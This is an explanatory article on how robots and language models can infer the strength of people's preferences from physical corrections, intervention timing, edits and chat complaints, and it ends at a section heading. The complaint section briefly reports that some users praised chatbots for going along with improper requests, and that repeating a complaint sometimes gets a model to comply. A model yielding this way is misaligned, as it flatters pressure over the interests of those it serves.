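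That extra effort is a confound because it comes from the robot's mistake. In one simulation, a clumsy person tried to lower a cup but tended to pull it toward their body as well. They corrected the robot during 5.24 time steps on average when it learned from every change, but only 3.56 when it learned only from the largest. Their preference was the same in both cases, but using correction time to measure how much they cared would have given a value 47 percent higher when the robot learned from every change.

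The second robot learned about one feature at a time, the remedy that Losey and colleagues propose. They assume that the person means each push to change a single weight. Ideally, the robot would calculate how changing each weight on its own would alter its path, then pick the weight whose effect looks most like the push. This takes too long during a task. But if changing a weight mainly affects its own feature, the robot can update the weight of the feature that the push changed most.

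Suppose a person means to correct only height, and their push changes the height feature by 0.3 and the angle feature by 0.1. The robot updates only the weight on height, because height changed more. If a clumsier push changes height by 0.1 and angle by 0.2, the robot updates only the weight on angle, even though the person changed the angle by accident. This rule uses size for a new purpose, to infer which feature the person meant to correct.

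Twelve people tested both versions on the same kind of robot arm. In one task the robot carried a cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. The researchers told participants how each version learned but not how to teach it.

On the harder task, the robot that learned one feature at a time ended with weights much closer to the correct ones. On the easier task, there was no significant difference in the weights overall. The one-at-a-time robot kept the cup's angle closer to ideal but was significantly worse at learning the right height, which was the only thing that needed correcting. On both tasks, it made fewer updates in the wrong direction. Participants also thought it was better at learning what they meant and left them less to undo, though they did not feel more successful.

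People used about the same force and time with both versions, but on the harder task one robot got a much better estimate of the weights than the other.

Learning one feature at a time does not help if the robot has no feature for what the person cares about. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who wants a robot to keep cups close to the table, but the robot's reward function has no feature for distance from the table. When the person pushes down, the robot attributes the push to whichever of its features changed, so a harder push would only make it learn the wrong thing faster.

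Along with the weights, Bobu and colleagues' robot estimates a number, β, that measures how well its features can explain what the person did. At β = 0 the person might as well be acting at random, and a very high β means they are doing exactly what the weights predict. If no set of weights makes a push likely, β falls and the robot learns little from the push. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with many features can nearly always find some explanation for a push, so it may mistake a missing feature for slight clumsiness by the person until it has seen many corrections.

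### Using only the direction

Jin, Murphey and colleagues argue in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (2020) that robots should ignore the size of a correction. Methods like the one above assume that the corrected path is better than the original. If the arm is 10 centimetres from where Ben wants it, and overshooting is as bad as falling short by the same distance, any movement in the right direction of less than 20 centimetres is an improvement. When the arm is 1 centimetre away, the movement has to be less than 2 centimetres. The range of acceptable sizes shrinks as the robot gets better, so people increasingly overshoot.

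Direction doesn't have this problem. However close the robot is to the desired path, half of all possible push directions would improve its path, if the push is small enough. A robot that ignores size only needs the person to push in one of those directions.

A robot can learn how much a feature matters from the directions of pushes alone, because each direction rules out some of the possible weights, just as a purchase at a posted price rules out the possibility that the buyer values the item at less than that price. Suppose the weight on distance from the carpet is between 0 and 8. The robot tries 4, and Ben pushes the mop further away, so the weight must be more than 4. It tries 6, and he pushes the mop back, so the weight is between 4 and 6. It tries 5, and one more push narrows the range to a width of 1.

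With several weights, the possible values fill a region in a space with one dimension per weight. Each correction defines a flat cut through the robot's current guess, and the robot discards everything on one side. Jin and colleagues place each guess at the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region, which guarantees that each cut removes a minimum share of what is left, such as at least a fifth when there are five weights. They prove that the guesses approach the true weights as long as the person's corrections, averaged where necessary, point in a direction that improves the path.

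They compared their direction-only method with an older one that uses the size of corrections, in a simulated task of swinging a pendulum upright. Larger corrections made the older method learn faster, but at the largest of three sizes it became unstable after about 30 corrections, when it had nearly succeeded. At the smallest size it stayed stable but learned slowly. The direction-only method worked equally well at all three sizes.

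Seventeen volunteers then taught two simulated robots by pressing keys. One was an arm that had to avoid an obstacle, and the other was a small drone that had to fly through a gate. Everyone did five rounds of each task with each method. Holding a key longer made the correction larger, but only one of the methods took this into account.

| Measure | Game | Direction only | Direction and size |
|---|---|---|---|
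| Rounds that succeeded | Arm | 97.65% | 80% |
| | Drone | 94% | 82% |
| Corrections per successful round | Arm | 3.7 | 11.2 |
| | Drone | 3.3 | 12.2 |
| Failed rounds before steady success | Arm | 0 | 0.82 |
| | Drone | 0 | 0.24 |

All these differences were significant except the last. In a further test, one person used three corrections to teach a real drone to fly through a gate.

The advantage is large, but ignoring size may not explain all of it. The two methods also update their weights differently, and discarding a whole slice of possibilities is a bigger step than the other method's small adjustments. Holding a key down is also easier than pushing an arm, so setting the size took participants little more than a moment. The result is evidence that people find it hard to choose the right size, but it is weaker evidence about whether physical effort reflects how much a person cares.

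The volunteers' few corrections also didn't determine the weights. A round ended as soon as the robot completed the task, and several different sets of weights can produce a successful path. In the pendulum simulation, the path became correct after about 10 corrections, while the weights took about 20. The older method sometimes settled on the wrong weights and still produced the right path. A robot can therefore behave as its owner wants without having learned how much each feature matters, and the error may appear only when the robot has to make an unfamiliar trade-off.

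Other recent methods also give size a smaller role. In *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026), people's corrections determine which combinations of joint movements the robot may try, and the robot learns how far to go through practice. In each of three tasks, two or three such combinations accounted for at least 96 percent of the squared size of the corrections. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* turns 876 corrections from 120 people into pairwise comparisons and has no term for how hard anyone pushed.

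### Corrections that belong together

Even the direction of a push can mislead a robot that treats each push as a separate event. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, give the example of two robot arms carrying a full grocery bag toward the wet side of a table. The owner wants the bag on the dry side and doesn't want the arms to squeeze or stretch it, but can push only one arm at a time. The first push moves one arm the right way but deforms the bag, and a second push on the other arm restores its shape. A robot that considers only the first push will conclude that the owner doesn't care about the bag.

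Their method gives each possible set of weights a score for the whole sequence of K corrections:

D = Σ δ^(K−t) R(path after correction t) − γ Σ ‖push t‖²

The first sum adds up the reward of the path after each correction, and δ makes the earlier ones count for less. The second is the effort penalty. As before, the penalty for the pushes the person made is the same for every set of weights. But Li and colleagues compare D with the highest score a person with those weights could have achieved in the same number of corrections. The effort penalty limits that highest score, so the penalty still affects the result.

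The earlier example with a constant value per centimetre shows the difference this makes. Suppose k is 1 and Ben moves the arm 3 centimetres. His score is 3w − 9, and the highest score he could have got is w²/4.

| Possible importance (w) | Score for moving 3 cm | Best possible score | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 12 | 27 | 36 | 9 |

A robot that used only the score would choose 12 over 6, and still larger values if there were no limit. Using the shortfall correctly gives an importance of 6, because someone who cared twice as much would have moved the arm 6 centimetres rather than 3. If pushing were twice as hard (k = 2), the same 3-centimetre push would indicate an importance of 12. A robot that had information about Ben's sore shoulder could therefore adjust its estimate.

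Finding the best possible score is slow because the robot has to consider when each push could have come and how strong it could have been. Li and colleagues compute these scores in advance for a sample of possible weights and store them, so the robot can learn during the task.

Nine people tested the method by pushing two real robot arms that carried a bag. The robot had to work out which of three sets of weights the researchers had asked the participants to teach. It was right 82 percent of the time when it considered the corrections as a sequence, 53 percent when it considered only the final path, and 31 percent when it treated each push separately, which is no better than guessing. In a simulated task with a single robot, the final path was about as informative as the sequence, probably because people could correct everything by the end.

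These results show the value of considering pushes together. They don't test the effort penalty, because all three methods included one. Picking one of three candidates is also much easier than measuring the strength of a preference on a continuous scale.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

A push on the arm is ambiguous partly because it changes several things at once. Dragging the arm away from a laptop also takes the arm away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. The October 2026 paper *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* proposes having the robot repeat the same motion while the person rearranges a virtual copy of the scene until the motion is acceptable. When the person moves only the laptop, the robot can tell that the correction is about the laptop.

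In one test, a cup stood next to the laptop, and the robot needed to avoid only the laptop. None of the four models compared could learn this from corrections to the arm, but one learned it from edits to the scene, using each object's position relative to the robot's hand. The researchers made all the corrections themselves, so ordinary users' corrections might be less clear.

The paper also suggests that a correction can reveal how much a person values a preference relative to the drawbacks of the movement, if the person places the correction at the boundary of acceptability, where the robot's behaviour becomes just good enough. Suppose each extra 10 centimetres between the robot's path and the laptop makes a delivery two seconds slower. If Ben moves the path to 30 centimetres and stops there, the last 10 centimetres were worth at least two seconds to him and the next 10 would be worth less.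 His preference is measured in seconds of delay, regardless of how hard he pushed.

Edits to the scene must also have a cost if they are to show how much Ben cares. Dragging a virtual laptop takes almost no effort, so he might put it at the far end of the room, which would show only that its old position was too close. If moving it takes up space he needs for something else, where he stops is more informative. Even then, one stopping point reflects both importance and distance, as one push does, so the robot would have to see where he stops at two or more different costs to separate them. The paper leaves to future work how to recover the weights from such edits and how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene.

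## When people step in, and what their silence means

People who supervise a robot spend most of their time not touching it. Someone who could take control and doesn't has also made a choice, but methods that learn only from pushes don't use the time when no one intervenes.

Korkmaz and Bıyık designed MILE, short for model-based intervention learning, to learn both from when people intervene and from when they don't. In their example, a robot moves quickly toward a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. Most people would intervene because they expect the robot to hit the jar and break it. They would be less likely to intervene if the jar were plastic. The decision depends on what the person thinks the robot is about to do and how bad that would be.

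### A formula for taking over

MILE uses the noisy threshold model, with the gain written as the difference between two actions:

P(person takes over) = Φ(Q(own action) − average Q(robot's action) − c)

As before, Q is the value of an action, the total reward the person can expect after it. The average covers everything the person thinks the robot might do, because they have to decide whether to take over before they see what it does. c is the effort of taking over.

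Suppose that, in units of Ben's typical error, keeping the jar on the counter is worth 10 to him, whether he or the robot steers around it. A broken glass jar is worth 0, and a plastic jar on the floor is worth 8. Taking over subtracts 2 from the value of the outcome.

| Jar | Chance of a collision, as Ben sees it | Gain from taking over | Chance that he takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 40% | 4 | 98% |
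| Plastic | 40% | 0.8 | 12% |
| Glass | 10% | 1 | 16% |

Ben probably stays in his chair in both of the last two rows, in one because a fall would hardly matter and in the other because he trusts the robot. An observer can't tell these cases apart without knowing what Ben expected.

MILE therefore trains two neural networks together. One is the robot's policy, which picks its actions, and the other is a "mental model" that estimates what the person expects the robot to do. The values are also unknown, but MILE treats people as noisy maximizers, as Losey and colleagues did. The difference in value between two actions then equals the difference between the log probabilities of a person choosing them, and MILE takes those probabilities from the policy being trained.

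Training adjusts both networks until the formula predicts when people took over and when they did not. It also makes the policy more likely to do what people did while they were in control. The finished robot uses only the policy.

In four simulated tasks, MILE did best or tied for best against five other methods. But MILE's own formula determined when the simulated supervisors took over, which probably gave MILE an advantage. A test with a real robot arm and a human supervisor avoided this problem. The robot had to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole, which it could not do at first. After four rounds of three supervised attempts each, it succeeded 80 percent of the time.

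Ten people then supervised the same task, taking over about 30 to 40 percent of the time. MILE predicted their interventions better than both a rule that always predicted no intervention and a neural network trained on the earlier rounds. This is evidence that the formula partly describes how real supervisors behave, though many other formulas might also beat those two.

Korkmaz and Bıyık set c by hand for each task rather than measuring it. They used 60, 75 and 150 for three simulated tasks with a robot arm and 70 for the real one. The values differ partly because each task has its own scale. In the simulations, they also tuned c to keep interventions below 30 percent. Setting c this way may be good enough for teaching a robot a task, but not for measuring how much a person cares. If someone intervenes half the time, the formula implies that the gain equals c, so doubling the chosen c doubles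 the estimated gain.

### People react to stalls

MILE's formula uses only the current situation, but Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people may wait to see whether a robot recovers. A later experiment suggests that this is common.

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks, for 24 training runs in total. All eight had experience controlling robots remotely. For each task, the researchers trained a strong reference policy, which let them estimate the value of any situation or action.

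The robot's individual actions were about equally good just before people took over and at other times. Its recent progress was not. People tended to take over after its prospects had stopped improving or had started to get worse. The researchers then tested three rules on data they had held back:

| Rule for predicting a takeover | Predictions that were right | Takeovers that it caught |
|---|---|---|
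| Guess at random, as often as people took over | 8% | 8% |
| The robot's current action is poor | 11% | 45% |
| Recent progress has stalled | 18% | 61% |

The stall rule is the best of the three, but more than four in five of its predictions were wrong. The second rule also differs from MILE's formula because it has no term for effort or for what the person expects. The paper describes participants as intervening when they judged the robot to be failing or making too little progress. If the researchers explained the task to participants in those words, they may have encouraged the pattern they found.

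Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, studied 3,585 physical corrections that 120 people made to a robot's motion. A program that tracked seven features of the motion was better at predicting whether and when people would correct the robot than one that tracked only the efficiency of its path. The researchers conclude that people respond to the history of a motion as well as to the current moment. But both programs had access to that history, so the comparison better supports the claim that people care about more than efficiency.

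### Can waiting be rational?

These findings are evidence against the assumption that supervisors compare single actions, but weaker evidence against the assumption that they weigh drawbacks and benefits, because a stall changes what a reasonable person expects.

Suppose the mop robot is stuck against a table leg. Ben thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it can free itself and, if it can, a 50 percent chance that it will do so in any ten seconds. Walking over would take him 20 seconds. He should wait another ten seconds if the chance that the robot frees itself in that time, multiplied by the 20 seconds he would save, is worth more to him than avoiding the delay.

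| Time stuck so far | Chance that it gets free in the next ten seconds | Ben waits if the delay costs him less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 40% | 8 seconds of effort |
| 10 seconds | 33% | 6.7 |
| 20 seconds | 25% | 5 |
| 30 seconds | 17% | 3.3 |

If Ben gets up after 20 seconds, avoiding every ten seconds of delay is worth between 5 and 6.7 seconds of effort to him. The timing of an intervention can therefore give both a lower and an upper bound on how much someone cares. But the bounds depend heavily on how much Ben trusts the robot. If avoiding every ten seconds of delay is worth 6 seconds of effort to him and he starts out 95 percent sure that the robot can free itself, he will wait 40 seconds instead of 20.

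Experienced supervisors seem to wait longer. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people watch a simulated robot explore four tunnels and help it once in each. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the others. One participant with intermediate experience waited 10 to 20 seconds after the robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time. The robot explored more ground after help from intermediate and experienced supervisors than it did alone, while help from novices made no significant difference. Only five participants were experienced, but the pattern is a reason not to treat a quick intervention as a sign of strong feeling.

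The quality of people's corrections is harder to reconcile with MILE, which models the supervisor as a slightly unreliable expert. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' data, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 percent of corrections. In 30.1 percent of the stretches when a person had control, the robot ended up further from finishing the task. People's actions during takeovers implied a route to the goal about 3.2 times as long as the best one, compared with 1.9 times when they demonstrated the task from the start.

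People may have overrated their own skill, or found the controls awkward, since they steered the arm with a 3D mouse and couldn't rotate its gripper. They may also have had a different plan from the reference policy, such as grasping an object from the other side. In each case, taking over is still evidence that the person expected the gain to be worth the effort, but the improvement they achieved is a poor measure of what they expected. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' method, the robot uses corrections as hints about what to try, without assuming that they are the best actions.

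### Choosing between a correction and the off switch

Which kind of feedback a person chooses to give, which Jeon and colleagues call the "meta-choice", is also evidence. In their simulation, a robot heads for a goal across a patch of lava, and the person can either correct its path or switch it off. In one version, every available correction also leads through lava, so the best choice is to switch the robot off.

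An invented example shows how much the choice can add. Reaching the goal is worth 10 minutes to Cleo. Each square of lava the robot crosses lowers that value by L minutes, and the robot has to learn L. Its planned path crosses three squares, and the best correction crosses one. Switching the robot off is therefore worth 0 to her, letting it continue is worth 10 − 3L, and correcting it is worth 10 − L.

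If the off switch is the only control and she presses it, then 10 − 3L is below 0, so L is more than 3.3. If she could have corrected the robot but switched it off instead, then 10 − L is also below 0, so L is more than 10. The option to correct the robot therefore triples the minimum value of L that we can infer from her switching it off.

| What Cleo does | L if she had no other control | L if she had both | L if she had both and correcting takes 4 minutes of effort |
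|---|---|---|---|
| Switches the robot off | More than 3.3 | More than 10 | More than 6 |
| Corrects it | More than 0 | Between 0 and 10 | Between 2 and 6 |

If Cleo corrects the robot when she could have switched it off, that is also evidence that she wants it to reach the goal, since she accepted a square of lava to get it there. The last column adds an effort penalty, which Jeon and colleagues say would be easy to include. If correcting is hard work, Cleo may press the off switch just to avoid the effort, so pressing it is weaker evidence about lava. A correction becomes stronger evidence, because she could have stopped the robot without that effort.

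Real people don't choose this carefully, so Jeon and colleagues use a noisy version:

P(kind of feedback) is proportional to e^(β₀ × average reward from using that kind)

The number β₀ measures how well the person chooses between kinds of feedback, and at 0 the choice carries no information. In the simulation, a robot that took this choice into account made better decisions on new maps than one that ignored it, and its advantage grew with β₀.

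The simulated person always followed this formula. When they chose at random and the robot assumed they had chosen carefully, it learned badly wrong values. When they chose with at least moderate care, misjudging β₀ did much less harm. A visitor who knows only where the red button is may press it because of a crooked cushion, and a robot that assumed she had considered every alternative would greatly overestimate how much she minds.

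### Effort already spent on a room

People also leave evidence of what they want in places where they have lived or worked. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes Alice, who sends a robot to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. The vase is intact even though she has been walking around the room, so she has probably taken care to avoid it.

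An intact vase is stronger evidence that Alice cares about it the more often she has had the chance to break it. Suppose someone who didn't care about the vase would knock it over on one crossing in five, and someone who cared never would. If the robot initially puts the chance that Alice cares at 50 percent, one safe crossing raises it to 56 percent, and ten raise it to 90 percent.

Shah and colleagues' algorithm makes this kind of inference by simulating the past:

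1. Start with a guess at how much Alice values each feature of the room, such as broken vases or apples in a basket.
2. Work out which sequences of actions could have produced the room as it is now, and how likely each would be if the guess were right.
3. Adjust the guess to make the present state of the room more likely, and repeat.
4. Add the resulting values to the reward in the robot's instructions, and act on the total.

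In one test, the robot had no instructions. It had the information that a basket had once been empty and now held two apples, and it began picking apples.

The algorithm doesn't penalize effort. Picking an apple only uses up time Alice could have spent on something else, so the robot has to assume how long she has been at work. If it assumes she had only a few steps, two picked apples suggest that she wants apples. If it assumes she had 100 steps, the same two apples suggest that she hardly cares, because she could have picked many more. An intact vase is stronger evidence that she wants it intact when the robot assumes a longer time, because she had more chances to break it.

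The robot can also be wrong about what Alice had a chance to do. When a vase stood far from any route she would have taken, the robot learned almost nothing about it and broke it on the way to its own goal. In another test, one of two batteries was gone and a toy train was still running. The robot correctly inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, but it also inferred that she didn't want batteries, because the two explanations fit the room almost equally well.

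All these tests took place in small grid worlds where the robot knew the effect of every action. In a real home, a neat row of shoes might be the work of a paid cleaner.

### Why people stay silent

MILE assumes that people leave a robot alone when its actions are good enough. Wang and colleagues tested a similar assumption in the shape-sorting experiment described earlier, using one version of their robot that was on course to fail in a quarter of the trials and another in three quarters. People withheld more necessary corrections from the worse robot and gave more unnecessary ones to the better robot, so silence was weaker evidence of approval for the worse robot. Tiredness may be part of the reason, since the worse robot made three times as many mistakes. Wang and colleagues had expected people to trust the better robot too much and so miss more of its mistakes.

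Misplaced trust can still cause silence elsewhere, and an observer then has to use the person's own beliefs, as with the insurance appeals. Suppose getting up takes Ada 2 minutes and would certainly save the carpet. The robot avoids the carpet on its own 30 percent of the time, but Ada believes it does so 95 percent of the time. If she stays seated, an observer who uses the true figure will conclude that a dry carpet is worth less than 2.9 minutes to her (2 divided by 0.7). An observer who uses her belief will conclude only that it is worth less than 40 minutes (2 divided by 0.05).

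Some people are silent because they haven't noticed anything wrong. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tunnels, the robot turned into a long passage it had already explored instead of a shorter new one. Only a few participants spotted and corrected this, although supervising the robot was their only job. Someone cooking dinner while a robot cleans would probably miss much more.

Others notice the problem but have no safe way to act. If a robot is carrying a pan of boiling oil too close to a child, grabbing its arm could spill the oil, so a parent who stands still may care more than anyone else in the room. In the threshold model, the danger makes c so large that the parent's silence puts almost no upper limit on how much they care. A robot that assumed the parent could easily have stepped in would instead conclude that the parent cares little. Jeon and colleagues warn about this kind of error,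 since the robot usually has to guess what options the person had.

Silence may also be part of how someone teaches. *When Bayesians take over* (2025) models how parents decide whether to help a struggling child, and finds that they consider how likely the child is to succeed alone. A parent who holds back may want very much for the child to learn. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues found in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* that people use different strategies to train a learning program, with some staying silent when an action is right and others when it is wrong. Programs that infer a trainer's strategy can learn significantly faster.

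A robot can rule out some of these explanations by asking. Most of Jiang and colleagues' participants said they would rather have the robot request help than have to notice problems themselves. A question gets the attention of people who weren't watching and lets those who can't safely reach the robot respond. But answering takes much less effort than stepping in. If the robot stops at the edge of the carpet and asks whether to go around, Ada and Ben can both say yes without getting up, and their answers won't show which of them would have crossed the room.

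## Edits, repeated requests and response times in language models

People who correct a language model put their effort into reading, checking and typing, and software can log some of this effort without asking them anything. Researchers have tried to learn from the edits people make to drafts, the complaints they type into chatbots, and the time they take to choose between two answers.

### The length of an edit

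Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, proposed measuring an edit's cost to the user by its size. In each round of their protocol, the user sets a task, the assistant writes a draft, and the user edits it or leaves it alone. The assistant's cost for the round is the edit distance between the draft and the edited text, and it aims to minimize the total over all rounds.

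Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Gao and colleagues count these in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Changing "Sales rose 12 percent in May" to "Sales rose 21 percent in early May" takes one substitution and one insertion, so the distance is 2 if each word is one token.

Their method, CIPHER, leaves the language model unchanged. After a user makes a substantial edit, CIPHER prompts the model to describe a preference that would explain the changes, such as "bullet points". For a new task, it finds the descriptions from the most similar earlier tasks, merges them and adds the result to the prompt. Users can read and correct these descriptions.

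In the main test, GPT-4 simulated a user with a different hidden preference for each source of documents, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and questions and answers for film reviews. Over 200 rounds with an assistant that learned nothing, GPT-4 made 48,269 tokens of edits to summaries and 31,103 to emails. The best versions of CIPHER reduced this editing by just under a third for summaries and almost three quarters for emails.

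The simulated user had no penalty for effort. It checked each draft against its preference and rewrote those that didn't meet it, so it never skipped a small fix to save effort. The test is therefore good evidence that CIPHER reduces edit distance, but it could not show whether edit distance measures effort. Three people also edited a small set of drafts, but they followed preferences the researchers had given them.

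Gao and colleagues assume that a greater edit distance generally means more effort. An invented example shows how badly this can fail. Suppose Ben makes five changes to a report:

| Change | Edit distance | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a page he doesn't need | 400 | 1 second |
| Moves a 100-word paragraph to the end | About 200 | 5 seconds |
| Replaces a client's name throughout with one command | 60 | 10 seconds |
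| Rewrites a clumsy sentence | 15 | 1 minute |
| Corrects one sales figure after checking the accounts | 1 | 1 hour |

The two columns rank the changes in opposite orders. If Ben was sure that each change would work, the threshold model implies that correcting the figure is worth more than an hour to him and removing the page is worth more than a second. An assistant that minimised edit distance would get 399 such figures wrong to avoid writing one unnecessary page.

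Edit distance, like the size of a push on a robot arm, depends on how far the draft is from what the user wants as well as on how much they care. Someone who prefers a formal tone may have to change every sentence to get it, yet care far more about a single wrong number. Recording time would help, but a keystroke log would leave out the hour Ben spent with the accounts, and a log of how long the document was open would include his phone calls.

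### Three ways to learn from the same edit

An edit is also more than a cost. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that a developer can use each one in three ways:

- As a demonstration, by training the model to write the edited text.
- As a preference, by training the model to favour the edited text over its own draft, for example with DPO.
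- As a reward, by training a second model to predict how much editing a draft will need, and then training the first to write drafts that need little.

They prove a guarantee for each, and the one for demonstrations depends on how thoroughly people edit. If a user has at least a 20 percent chance of turning any draft into the ideal one, the edited drafts are, as a group, at least a fifth closer to the ideal than the originals. A model that imitates the edited drafts may get no closer than that, however many edits it trains on.

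Learning from preferences doesn't have this limit, because an edit that fixes only half the faults still shows the direction of improvement. But the logs must cover the kinds of answer that the trained model might write. Learning from rewards works best when edit distance follows a simple pattern that the second model can learn.

The guarantees for demonstrations and preferences also need an assumption about users. For any two texts A and B, the chance that a user changes A into B, divided by the chance that they change B into A, must equal the ideal model's chance of writing B divided by its chance of writing A. With this assumption, the edits follow a Bradley-Terry model in which the gap between two drafts is the difference in how much editing each would need. The theory therefore assigns a strength to each preference but measures it in edit distance, so Ben's hour of checking would add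 almost nothing to it.

In the experiments, a language model again played the user. A "strong" user fixed everything it disliked, while a "weak" user had the same preferences but acted on only some of them each time. Misra and colleagues trained a small model on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails and tested it on 200 new tasks with the strong user. The table gives the average edit distance as a share of the draft's length, so lower is better.

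| How the model used the edits | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| As demonstrations | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| As preferences | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| As both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

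As the theory predicts, imitation helped much less with summaries when the edits were incomplete. Learning from preferences did well on emails, but when the edits came from the strong user, it produced worse summaries than no training. The last row describes a system that keeps all the trained models and mostly uses the one whose output has needed the least editing so far. Misra and colleagues favour it because it never falls far behind the best method. However, its largest shortfall was 0.159, against 0.161 for the model trained on both at once, and this difference is much smaller than the variation between runs.

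They found learning from rewards too hard to implement and did not test it, so edit size affected only the choice between finished models. The two simulated users also illustrate a confound. Both wanted exactly the same text, and the weak user's edits were shorter only because it did less of the work at a time.

### Complaints in chat logs

When a chatbot's answer disappoints them, most people type another message instead of editing the answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied such messages in two public collections of conversations. LMSYS comes from a website where people compare chatbots, and WildChat from a service that gave people free access to GPT models in return for their chat logs.

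They read 109 conversations and labelled every user message after the first, looking for praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, saying the answer was wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for something that was missing. More than half of these messages contained feedback, and very little of it was praise. Feedback is probably less common in ordinary use, because the LMSYS conversations came from a set in which other researchers had already found feedback.

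Finding these messages automatically is harder. When Liu and colleagues gave whole conversations to GPT-4o-mini, it found only 36 percent of the messages that contained feedback, and 39 percent of the messages it picked out contained none. The task isn't easy for people either, as two of the researchers often disagreed about which kind of feedback a message contained.

Liu and colleagues then looked for causes of complaint other than a poor answer. Refusals explained little, since they made up less than 3 percent of answers and were about as common before praise as before complaints. Poorly written requests may explain some complaints in LMSYS, but not in WildChat. In LMSYS, the requests that led to negative feedback were slightly worse than average. Praise was an unreliable sign of quality, because some users praised a model for going along with an improper request, or to encourage it to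 go further.

None of these labels records how much the user minded. Liu and colleagues treat a user's first and fifth complaints as equally important, but acknowledge that feedback at different stages should probably have different weights. A fifth complaint may come from someone who cares a great deal, or from someone who has found that repeating a complaint sometimes gets a model to comply.

### Why training on complaints helped on only one test

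To find out whether complaints could improve a model, Liu and colleagues collected requests that had led to one and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers. It wrote some from the request alone and others with the complaint in view. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to give the new answers to the original requests. GPT-4 scored the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written for the purpose, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which are longer and harder and come from real users. These are the scores after training on WildChat data:

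| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Most of Mistral's gain came from copying a better model, since random requests produced it too. Adding the complaints raised Mistral's and Vicuna's scores on MT-Bench but lowered them on WildBench. With LMSYS data, adding the complaints again lowered both models' WildBench scores but raised only Vicuna's MT-Bench score.

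Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. Training on past failures may help with easy tasks but not hard ones. Or it may teach a model to guess at what users want but haven't said, which does harm when the instructions are already clear. Suppose a user asks for a pasta recipe, gets one with bacon and replies that it should be vegan. A model trained to give the vegan recipe in response to the first message learns to add a condition that most people asking for pasta don't want.

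*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, September 2026) suggests a third explanation, that the scoring missed some of the improvement. The researchers took 500 good answers to hard questions and planted an error in each, using four methods, one of which was to delete a crucial detail. For example, a command to delete inactive accounts from a database became a command to delete all accounts. A model then tried to improve the answer, either with a simulated user's explanation of how to fix the error or with no feedback. The researchers did the same with 1,000 real complaints.

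They also had a stronger model judge which of the two improved answers was better. The last column of the table covers the cases in which only the answer written with feedback fixed the fault.

| Faults and model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | Under 50% | About 80% | 81% |
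| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Feedback helped in every row, and the judge often missed the improvement. When the planted error was the only change, the judge chose the original answer over the damaged one at least 96 percent of the time. But without feedback, models tended to polish the style of an answer and leave the error in place, and the judge seems to have favoured the polish. The larger model also judged errors less accurately when it had been unable to fix them without help (72 percent correct) than when it could fix them alone (88 percent).

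Even telling the models only that something was wrong raised the share of planted errors they fixed, by 3 percentage points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller. A full explanation raised it by 9 and 32 points. The user's checking had produced information that the model didn't have, as did Ben's hour with the accounts, although his correction changed only one word.

The figures for real complaints are less certain because another model judged whether each fault had been fixed, and it agreed well with human annotators on planted errors but only weakly on real complaints. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also set aside about half of the real complaints because, like the request for a vegan recipe, they expressed one person's taste. They trained no models, so they can't tell whether Liu and colleagues' models were better than their WildBench scores suggest. GPT-4 scored both benchmarks, so poor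 judging explains the difference only if GPT-4 judged the harder questions less accurately. That is plausible, since judges did worst on the errors that were hardest to find.

### Slow choices and long corrections

Choosing between two answers takes a person time, as does writing a correction. But a longer response time (the time taken to choose) usually means a weaker preference, whereas more time spent on a correction may mean a stronger one.

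A labeler comparing two answers spends the time finding out which is better. They soon stop if one is plainly better and keep looking if the two are nearly equal, so a labeler who took an hour would probably have no strong preference for either. Ben, however, already knows that he wants the right sales figure, so the hour he spends getting it is evidence of how much he wants it.

### The drift-diffusion model

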